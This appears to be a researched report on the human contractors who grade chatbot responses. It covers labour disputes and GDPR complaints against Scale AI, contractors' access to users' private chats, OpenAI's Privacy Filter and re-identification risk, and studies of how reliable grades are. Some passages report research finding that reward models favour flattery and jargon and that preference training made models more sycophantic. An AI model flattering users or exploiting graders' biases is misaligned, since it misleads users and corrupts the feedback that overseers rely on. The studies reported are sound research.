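In December 2024, a former Outlier worker named Steve McKinney sued Scale in California. He alleges a bait-and-switch in which workers received less pay than they had signed up for. According to *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*, a Computerworld article, he says that software assigned the tasks, and that Scale reduced or refused payment when a task ran past its time limit and didn't pay workers for reading project guidelines. Nearly two years later, the DiPLab interviewees described a similar penalty for exceeding time limits.

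An unnamed source gave The Guardian Scale's side of the dispute over rates, saying that pay changes after recruitment only if workers opt in to different, lower-paid projects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the workers. For example, someone who joined for a project at $30 an hour may find that it has ended and that they can either accept the only one left, at $18, or earn nothing. Whether Scale misled them depends largely on what the advertisement promised and how long the better-paid work lasted.

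The arguments about pay depend partly on whether the workers are employees. Outlier describes them as independent contractors, who don't get the minimum wage or overtime pay that the law guarantees to employees. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control and does work outside its usual business.

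Both could be difficult for a company like Scale. It sells AI companies the human feedback that graders produce. Time limits and screen monitoring also look like control, although graders' freedom to choose their hours and turn down projects supports the company's position.

In another proposed class action, workers say that Scale and its co-defendants failed to warn them during hiring how disturbing the work could be. The tasks often involved life-or-death scenarios, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary of the case on classaction.org. The workers report nightmares, insomnia and depression. The companies said they offered access to a therapist, but the plaintiffs allege that workers who asked for help got no response and that some faced retaliation after raising concerns.

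A chatbot has to respond sensibly to people who describe violence or say they want to die, and somebody may have to grade those responses. If companies use human graders, some exposure to disturbing material is therefore hard to avoid. That doesn't explain why a company would fail to warn applicants or would ignore requests for help, if either happened.

Litigation against Scale was ongoing in April 2026, when the company declined to discuss it with The Guardian. Workers on some platforms would find it hard to bring a joint claim. A 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation, cited by SOMO, found that one platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

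### Screen monitoring and the complaints in Europe

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Each concerns one Outlier worker. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo explains that Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and the workers complained in the countries where they live.

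The first grievance is about trackers, small pieces of software that report what someone does on a website. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which recounts Reuters' reporting. DiPLab and Reversing.Works counted 16 monitoring tools in their report, perhaps because they classified the tools differently.

A record of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, included in the Dutch complaint, shows connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. One of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to the French complaint as described in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). DiPLab found that such data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. noyb's lawyer, Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook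 should know which tasks people are working on. Facebook's parent company owns almost half of Scale.

noyb also says that workers had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona repeatedly, without being told why. It says that four of them asked Scale for copies of their personal data, which the GDPR entitles them to, and received no answer. noyb wants the regulators to consider fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

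Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect customers' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law.

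The fraud argument has some merit. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posing as a worker found people selling Outlier accounts that let buyers work under someone else's identity. Repeated face checks are one way to check whether the person working is the one who passed the tests. It is much less clear how sending details of a worker's activity to TikTok or LinkedIn would help, and preventing fraud does not justify leaving a request for personal data unanswered.

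Outlier also has a screen-monitoring tool, separate from these trackers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the notice Scale issued about it on 19 August 2026. On projects that use the tool, it takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. They could presumably also capture part of a user's conversation if the grader had it open.

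Scale normally deletes the pictures after seven days and the video after 90, but may keep pictures longer for an investigation. It says the tool can't use the webcam or microphone, or record keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. These limits apply only to this tool, so they don't contradict noyb's claim that Fullstory logged keyboard input.

An automated alert from the tool can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold payment, and in severe cases a single picture may be enough. Workers who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

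That makes Scale's appeal to consent less convincing. Under the GDPR, people must be able to give consent freely, and a worker who needs the money may not feel able to refuse. Scale seems to recognise this, because its notice explicitly relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the GDPR basis for screen monitoring. This basis requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected, and it could justify taking pictures on a confidential project without justifying advertising trackers. Scale's March 2026 privacy policy describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, so regulators will have to decide whether workers received a proper explanation and whether the sharing was lawful.

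### What AI companies gain and what it costs them

These platforms can supply graders quickly. Outlier says that a new applicant should have access to projects within a day or two, and Labelbox offers customers people who are "ready to work now". Customers can also stop ordering work without laying anyone off. For example, a company that needed a dozen people to grade answers about Hungarian tax law for two weeks would struggle to hire them itself and would have no work for them afterward.

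It also puts some distance between the AI company and the workers. All five of noyb's complaints name only Scale as a respondent, although the graders may have been improving Meta's or OpenAI's chatbot. If workers have a pay dispute with the platform, the AI company may not have to deal with them.

But the same distance means that the company may know little about how someone arrived at a grade. A score of 5 doesn't show whether the grader checked the facts or rushed to meet a time limit. Suppose a task pays $10 if the grader finishes within 20 minutes and half that if they take longer. Someone who takes the full 20 minutes earns $30 an hour. Someone who spends another five minutes looking up the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit gets $5 for 25 minutes' work, or $12 an hour. Yet people improved the Skywork reward model most when they followed a full procedure that included looking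 things up, so a platform that penalises slow work may discourage the most valuable part of human grading.

More people also handle confidential work, which Scale gives as one reason for monitoring its workers. But monitoring can't stop a contractor from talking to a reporter on another device, and several of OpenAI's contractors have talked to Cox.

Paying graders by the hour instead of by the task would remove the penalty for checking facts, though the customer might have to pay for slower work. On Alignerr, the payment method becomes permanent before a project enters its trial stage, so a company that chooses to pay by the task can't switch that project to hourly pay if the grades turn out to be careless.

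## What do graders see about users, and what are users told?

The screens that Scale monitors can show the private conversations of chatbot users, most of whom have probably never heard of Outlier. Workers' accounts of Meta's projects and leaked documents from OpenAI's projects give a fair idea of what graders can learn about these users.

### What Meta's contractors saw

In August 2025, Business Insider published accounts from four contractors who had reviewed Meta AI conversations through Outlier and Alignerr. Shibu reports that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, genders and hobbies. One contractor found personal information in more than half of the chats they reviewed. Two saw selfies that users in the United States and India had sent to the chatbot. According to Smith, some users also sent explicit photos.

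Contractors saw some of these details because users typed them into the chat, which Meta's privacy policy warns against, and others because Meta placed personal data beside the chat history. Careful users can avoid the first kind of exposure, but they cannot control the second and may not know it happens.

The contractors said users flirted with the chatbot and told it about their problems and the people in their lives, often mentioning where they lived or what they did for work. A complaint about a husband reveals little about an anonymous user, but it could do real damage if it appeared with a name and phone number.

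Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and tells them how to handle any personal information. It added that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information, in line with its published privacy policies and AI terms. Contractors on any project break Meta's rules if they share personal information without permission or misuse it.

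The point about personalisation answers part of the complaint. Suppose a user asks for weekend ideas and the chatbot suggests a climbing wall. A grader can't tell whether the suggestion was thoughtful or random without knowing whether the user likes climbing. But the grader doesn't need the user's phone number for this, and Meta's statement doesn't explain why any grader would need it.

Four contractors are a small sample, and people who are unhappy with a practice are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two of them had also worked for other clients and said that Meta's tasks were more likely to contain personal information, so their accounts probably don't describe the whole industry. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, classes the episode as an actual rather than potential harm to privacy. That label is for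 sorting news stories and doesn't mean that anyone investigated Meta.

### Project Lily's memory summaries

OpenAI's contractors see less, since the Project Lily dashboard doesn't show usernames. But Cox found that the "user memories summary" of past use that sometimes appears above the prompt can also include where the user may live and other personal context.

The summary may help graders spot flattery, but it also connects topics the user may have kept separate. Someone might ask about insomnia in one chat, a divorce in another and a tax debt in a third, and assume that anyone who read one would know nothing about the others. A summary could show all three to the same grader.

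OpenAI says on its help page that it shares the minimum amount of content its service providers need. Whether they need a memory summary depends on the task. A grader checking whether ChatGPT recommended shops in the right country needs to know where the user lives, but a grader penalizing emojis doesn't. The summary appears only on some tasks. OpenAI may include it only where it is relevant, but it has not explained how it decides.

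### How OpenAI removes personal details

De-identification means removing names and other identifiers from a conversation before someone else reads it. OpenAI does this for Project Lily with a version of its Privacy Filter. It has released another version for anyone to use, so outsiders can learn a lot about how the filter works.

Privacy Filter is a small language model that OpenAI adapted to label text instead of writing it. The model reads up to 128,000 tokens in a single pass and marks those that seem to belong to one of eight categories:

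- names of private individuals
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates
- account numbers, including bank and credit card numbers
- secrets, such as passwords

A second step joins neighbouring labels into complete passages, so the filter masks a whole address, not just the street name. Older tools mostly look for fixed patterns, such as the number of digits in a phone number. Privacy Filter also uses the surrounding text, which helps it mask information about a private person but leave the same kind of information alone when it is public.

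OpenAI's example is a work email about a product launch. The filter masks both people's names, the email address, the phone number, the project file number and the launch date. It leaves the subject line and the rest of the message unchanged. This protects the sender well enough, but if the user had asked ChatGPT to turn the email into a timetable, a grader could not check whether the timetable had the right launch date.

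On a corrected version of a standard test, the filter found 98% of the personal information, and about 97% of what it masked really was personal. A 2% miss rate adds up over a long conversation. If a chat contains 20 pieces of personal information and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real misses probably cluster, because a filter that misses an unusual surname once may miss it every time. Fewer chats would then leak anything, but some would leak the same name repeatedly.

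The filter can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. In one of OpenAI's tests on specialised text, it scored 54% on a combined measure of how much it caught and how accurately. Training it on a small amount of similar text raised the score to 96%. OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally, which may work better on the chats graders see than the public version would. OpenAI has not published figures for Project Lily itself.

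OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references to private people, and that it can mask too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. Its performance may also vary between languages, scripts and naming conventions. OpenAI says the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and that human review remains important for sensitive legal, medical and financial work. But a person who checks the filter's output has to read any private information it missed.

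The filter works only on text, so it could not have hidden the faces in the selfies that Meta's contractors saw.

### How a story can identify someone

A filter can catch every identifier on its list and still leave a recognisable person. Here is an invented prompt:

"I'm Helen Marsh, the only vet on the island. On 3 March I put down the ferry captain's dog after mixing up two sets of notes. He doesn't know yet. Help me write him a letter, and put my number at the bottom, 555 0142."

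If the filter works perfectly, the grader sees this:

"I'm NAME, the only vet on the island. On DATE I put down the ferry captain's dog after mixing up two sets of notes. He doesn't know yet. Help me write him a letter, and put my number at the bottom, PHONE."

A memory summary appears above it: "May live on the west coast of Scotland. Has asked for help with a divorce, poor sleep and the accounts of a small veterinary practice."

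A curious grader could probably identify Helen with a search engine in a few minutes, because few islands there have exactly one vet. A grader who lived on the island would recognize her without searching, and would know about her mistake, her divorce and her sleep. They would also know what had happened to the ferry captain's dog before he did, even though he may never have used ChatGPT and had no way to opt out.

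This happens because each added detail reduces the number of people who fit. Suppose a conversation reveals six ordinary facts about someone, each true of one person in 30. If the facts are independent, all six are true of one person in 30⁶, or 729 million. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so on average only one or two would fit. Facts about a person usually overlap, which makes them less revealing than this, but a single rare fact such as "the only vet on the island" makes up for a lot of overlap.

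OpenAI could also mask the island, the ferry and the vet's profession, leaving a prompt from someone who had accidentally killed somebody's dog. A grader could still judge whether the reply was kind, but not whether it suited a small place where the two people will meet at the harbour every week and a letter may be a strange way to break the news. Good advice often depends on the same details that identify someone, so better software can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

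The risk to Helen is probably small, because most graders have no reason to look anyone up. Project Lily also instructs graders to escalate tasks that contain personal information, though they might disagree about whether Helen's story counts once her name has been removed. But even a grader who never identifies her will have read something she thought she was telling only a machine.

### What the four companies say in their terms

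Whether users should have expected a person to read their chats depends partly on what the companies tell them. The main terms for personal accounts are as follows.

| Company | Default for training | How to refuse | What it says about human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | A switch in ChatGPT's data controls, or a temporary chat | Authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access chats to improve the model |
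| Meta | On | No switch in the United States; an objection form in the EU | Review may be automated or manual |
| Google | On | Turning off Keep Activity | Reviewers, some from outside firms, read a subset of chats |
| Anthropic | The user chooses | A switch in the privacy settings | People may review chats if the user has the setting on |

Meta gives its American users the least control. In November 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact looked into a viral post that told people how to opt out of Meta's AI training. The form the post recommended was only for reporting answers that contained someone's personal information. People can't keep their chats with Meta AI out of training, and they can't switch the chatbot off in Facebook, Instagram or Threads. They can switch it off in WhatsApp, but only one chat at a time. Meta discloses in general terms, on its page about training data, that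 it uses some user-generated data and that the labels on its data can include human ratings.

Anthropic's terms sound like the opposite, since a user's chats go into training only if the user allows it. But when Anthropic introduced this choice in August 2025, the switch in its notice to existing users was already on, so someone who clicked "Accept" just to get back to work agreed to training. That is still a clearer choice than an opt-out buried in a settings menu, though perhaps not by much.

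OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give business customers more protection than personal users by leaving their chats out of training unless the customer agrees. At OpenAI, this covers the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT, and programs that connect directly to its models. A nurse's question about a patient is therefore protected by default if it goes through the hospital's account, but a contractor might read it if the nurse uses a personal account. Businesses probably get better terms because their lawyers read them before signing.

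### Old chats and deleted chats

Changing a setting mostly protects future conversations. Opting out at OpenAI applies to new chats, and Google says the same about turning off Keep Activity. None of these companies can remove a single conversation from a model already trained on it.

OpenAI doesn't use ChatGPT's temporary chats to improve its models, but it keeps them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user later saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat, and the account's usual settings apply.

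When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) links the second exception to chats from users who allow their content to be used for training. A user who waits to delete a chat may therefore remove it from their own history but not from the data that graders use. OpenAI doesn't give a time limit for keeping de-identified copies.

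This exception has a technical reason. The more completely OpenAI cuts the link between a chat and an account, the harder it is to find that chat when the account holder wants it deleted. But even without that link, the vet's story would still be recognisable, and she could no longer delete it.

Under its 2025 notice, Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their own copy. Anthropic's August 2025 terms allowed it to keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed to their use in training, and 30 days if not.

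### Did OpenAI tell its users?

Before publishing the Project Lily story, Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. OpenAI also changed that page after receiving the questions, which could suggest that it disclosed the practice only once a reporter had found out.

A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page, from three months before the story, already had a section headed "Authorized human access to content". OpenAI also said there that it may send portions of users' content to service providers for "data annotation". Anyone who found the page and knew that annotation includes grading could have worked out that contractors might read their chats.

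The current version of the page is fairly clear about who may access content and why. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". It also says it logs all access to user content and trains the people with access in security and privacy. The phrase "a limited number" refers to OpenAI's own staff, and the page does not say how many contractors are involved, so a reader could easily imagine a dozen people rather than hundreds.

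OpenAI published this information on a page that few of the people affected are likely to open. The switch that controls training in ChatGPT is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which doesn't suggest that a stranger may read the conversation. Europeans who read the privacy policy will learn that OpenAI may use their content for training and shares personal data with vendors. But the list of vendors, which covers hosting, customer service, payments, web analytics and much else, doesn't mention graders or annotation.

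### The lawsuits in the United States

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, shortly after Cox's story. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A judge would have to certify the class before the two could represent anyone else.

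The figure of millions is plausible but unproven. If 300 graders each worked 40 hours a week and spent 15 minutes on a task, they would review 48,000 conversations a week, or about 2.5 million a year. Many contractors work fewer hours, but "hundreds" could mean considerably more than 300 graders.

This appears to be the only one of 2026's many lawsuits against OpenAI that is mainly about graders. Several others are easy to confuse with it:

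- *Lim v. OpenAI*, which Top Class Actions (2026) covered in May, is about tracking code that allegedly passed information from ChatGPT's website to other companies. The plaintiff wants $5,000 for each violation, or three times the actual damages.
- A proposed class action in October alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.
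- Eight state attorneys general sued the day after that case began, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report. The states coordinated their suits but filed them separately, and many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

OpenAI will probably use the same defence it has raised in another privacy case. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company asked a judge in August 2026 to throw out that suit. It argued that the plaintiff had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, and that these "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

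If a court accepts that argument, it could defeat much of the case about graders too. OpenAI can add that users could have opted out, that it hides their usernames, and that its help page described human access months before anyone sued. The plaintiffs can reply that agreeing to share data with third parties is different from agreeing to let a person read it. Most people know that an online service stores their words on another company's servers, but they don't assume that company's employees will read them.

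Facebook's transcription project in 2019 raised the same problem, since its users had agreed to transcription without knowing that a person might do it. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI have a somewhat weaker case than those users would have had, because OpenAI did mention human access on its help page. Their case may therefore depend largely on whether the court treats a help page as part of what users agreed to.

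### The duty to inform in Europe

The EU's GDPR requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them, at the time, what it will use the data for and who will receive it, or at least the categories of recipients. Contractors who read chats on OpenAI's behalf count as recipients.

OpenAI might reply that graders receive only de-identified text, and that text without names is no longer personal data. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),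 which monitors EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. If Deloitte had no reasonable way to identify the commenters, their comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the duty to inform applies when the data is collected, and the court judged it from the SRB's point of view. Because the SRB knew who had written each comment, it had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court to settle the remaining issues.

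Constantin concludes that the ruling settled the question that matters for Project Lily, because OpenAI had a duty to inform users from the moment it collected a conversation. This is probably right in principle but slightly overstated, because the case concerned Regulation 2018/1725, which governs the EU's own institutions, and not the GDPR, which governs companies. The two laws use nearly the same words, and courts are supposed to read them the same way, so a court would very likely apply the same reasoning to OpenAI, though none has yet done so for chatbot graders.

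The facts also differ in an important way, because the SRB had not mentioned Deloitte at all, whereas OpenAI tells Europeans that it shares personal data with vendors and service providers. OpenAI can argue that graders fall into that category and that the GDPR doesn't require it to name every firm. A regulator could answer that the list includes payment processors but omits the recipients users would most want to know about, the people who read their conversations. I expect any European case to depend more on this point than on whether a contractor could work out who Helen is.

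Users in Europe can also ask whether a company has annotated their personal data, and can ask for it to be corrected or deleted. Le Bonniec (2024), in *Another Path for AI Regulation*, explains that people have these rights because France's privacy regulator treats the annotation of personal data as a form of data processing. The rights could be hard to use, because a company that has separated a chat from its account may be unable to say whether a grader read it.

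European regulators have also limited how far a company can rely on warnings like OpenAI's request not to enter sensitive information. In 2024, a taskforce of national regulators wrote that anyone who offers ChatGPT to the public should assume that people will eventually enter personal data. Le Bonniec quotes the taskforce as saying that OpenAI remains responsible for that data and should not argue that it had prohibited people from entering it. The taskforce was mainly concerned that the model might repeat personal data to other users, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a contractor who reads it.

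In 2023, Italy's regulator temporarily restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about a month. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine is a poor precedent for a case about graders, both because of the reported annulment and because it did not concern graders. The complaints that noyb filed against Scale in October 2026 are about the graders' personal data, not the users'.

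OpenAI could avoid much of this dispute by adding one sentence beside the training switch saying that contractors may read some chats. Some users would then turn the switch off, probably including many of those with the most personal conversations. OpenAI would lose some of the chats in which flattery and bad advice do the most harm, which could make its chatbot worse. But users who left the switch on would know what they had agreed to.

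## How reliable are the grades?

Users who leave the training switch on give up some privacy so that the company can learn which responses are better, which it can do only if the grades are reliable. The published accounts of Project Lily include no figures on reliability, so the evidence comes mostly from research datasets.

### How often graders agree

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same pair of responses. Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. In 2022, the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors whom OpenAI hired without its screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its own researchers agreed about 73% of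 the time.

More recent agreement rates are not much higher. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement among its human graders. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and participants chose the answer they would like to receive, without a grading guide. Still, if people often change their minds about the same pair, two different people are unlikely to agree 95% of the time.

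Many datasets report a different measure, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. When a dataset records how much better one response is than another, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with that 0.46.

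*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset that Nvidia built with more than 6,400 graders from 77 countries and regions. That agreement is very high, but it was measured after filtering. Nvidia's team collected three to five verdicts on each pair of responses, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely.

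An earlier Nvidia dataset, with verdicts from Scale AI's graders, shows how much such filtering can raise kappa. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw verdicts. Keeping the three closest verdicts and dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest spread raised it to 0.843. Removing another 22% of tasks, in which the average verdict rounded to a tie, raised it to 0.878.

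Keeping only the verdicts that agree raises measured agreement even if the graders choose at random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins will land the same way up, and keeping only those three would give perfect agreement. The effect on Nvidia's data was weaker because its graders used a six-point scale and some pairs had only three verdicts. But the unfiltered figure of 0.489 is a much better guide to its graders' agreement than the filtered 0.878. The filtered data may still be better for training, depending on whether the filter removed mistakes or differences of opinion.

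### Carelessness and taste

Two graders may disagree because one of them misread the prompt, or because they like different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions), and the graders. It also separates random variation from systematic variation. Collecting more grades will cancel out random slips but not a stable difference of taste.

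Taste seems to matter more than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual verdicts behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They looked for pairs on which graders disagreed about the better response and at least one grader had a strong preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the pairs to work out the causes, and often found more than one:

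| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |

When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Graders could reasonably disagree about which is better, since one may want a list of things to consider and another a quick answer. Disagreements in the errors row are the most likely to come from carelessness, because one grader may have missed a mistake that another noticed. The researchers inferred these causes from reading the responses, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

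A grading guide could settle the necklace question by telling graders to prefer short answers. Graders would then agree more often, but many users might still prefer the long answer.

If a company keeps only the majority verdict, it records a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when graders had split as when they had agreed, even when trained on every grader's verdict instead of the majority's. The researchers captured disagreement better with a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response, because a wide range can indicate that people will disagree.

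Hiring graders from several countries captures only some of these differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Opinions varied widely within every country, so graders from India, for example, wouldn't all share one view.

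Graders also can't choose a response they aren't shown. The Meta researchers tested 21 language models and found that their English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four responses leaned towards tradition, or none leaned towards security over self-expression. If someone is grieving and all four responses suggest a support group, graders who would have preferred a prayer can't express that in their grades. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%.

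OpenAI has tried asking people for their reasons. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated responses to contested questions and wrote criteria for judging them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context, so no response could fully satisfy both. The team also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which it admits often reflects the dominant views among participants. Scores based on the criteria predicted one person's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, but matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A chatbot trained on such scores could therefore please the group on average but disappoint many of its members.

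### From agreement to accuracy

Some comparisons do have a right answer, because one response contains a mistake or ignores the user's request. For these, the agreement rate gives some idea of how accurate the graders are. Suppose each grader picks the right response with probability p, and graders make their mistakes independently. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

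If they agree 73% of the time, p is about 0.84, so each grader is right about 84% of the time. With three graders, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

On these assumptions, a majority of five contractors would be right about 97% of the time, so a company can get quite accurate verdicts even if each contractor is fairly unreliable.

The agreement equation has a second solution, p = 0.16, because graders who were wrong 84% of the time would agree as often as graders who were right 84% of the time. We can reasonably assume that most graders do better than chance, but we can't prove it from the agreement rate.

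The assumption that graders err independently is much less safe. If the 14-day deadline in the reply to the angry tenant is wrong, a grader who doesn't know the law will probably miss it, and the next two graders will probably miss it for the same reason.

Suppose one comparison in ten contains a trap like this, and 90% of graders fall for it. If each grader is right about 83% of the time on the other nine, the overall agreement rate is still 73%.

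| | Independent mistakes | One comparison in ten is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 73% | 73% |
| One grader is right | 84% | 76% |
| A majority of three is right | 93% | 83% |
| A majority of five is right | 97% | 87% |

Adding graders makes the verdicts on the traps less accurate. A single grader gets a trap right 10% of the time, but a majority vote of five is right less than 1% of the time. Even with a thousand graders per comparison, overall accuracy would not rise above 90%. A company that knew only how often its graders agreed could not tell which column described them.

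Agreement among AI graders is also hard to interpret. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. They may have been more accurate than people, or they may have shared more habits.

### Length, layout and tone

Anything that sways most graders in the same direction has much the same effect as a trap involving an obscure fact, and a confident tone seems to sway them this way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of online workers to mark errors in chatbot responses and another group to score the responses from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

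The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the responses themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall score (0.68), but the researchers couldn't tell how much assertiveness raised the scores and how much better responses sounded more assertive. Their own checks weren't perfectly neutral, since they knew what they were testing.

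Most of these workers were paying attention. As a test, the researchers sometimes included a response to a different prompt, and workers rated it lower than the proper response more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark the misplaced responses as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. They seem to have formed an overall opinion and then found errors to match it. Project Lily's graders might do something similar if they decide on a score before they mark the passages that justify it.

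Length influences grades less consistently. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940, a difference of less than 2%. But the effect may depend on language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI graders in several languages, found that people chose the longer response most often in Hindi, 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. A longer response may contain more relevant material, so some of this preference could be justified.

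Controlled experiments can separate length from content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

The researchers looked for the cause in a sample of the human judgments used to train such models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon. A slight preference in the grades may therefore become a strong one in the reward model, and reinforcement learning can exaggerate it further. People liked lists, however, nearly as much as the models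 did.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on preferences that people around the world had given two years earlier, then invited 530 of the same people back to compare the trained models with the original without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the trained models, but the training had also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The participants were judging their own conversations, so the study is better evidence about users' ratings than about contractors' grades.

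*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that an answer's opening words or how quickly it appears may also sway the vote. Paid graders have more reason to read to the end, but a time limit gives them a reason to skim.

### Did the grader do the work?

Some graders use a chatbot to do their grading. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand people, and two of them knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but nobody has published a count. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse.

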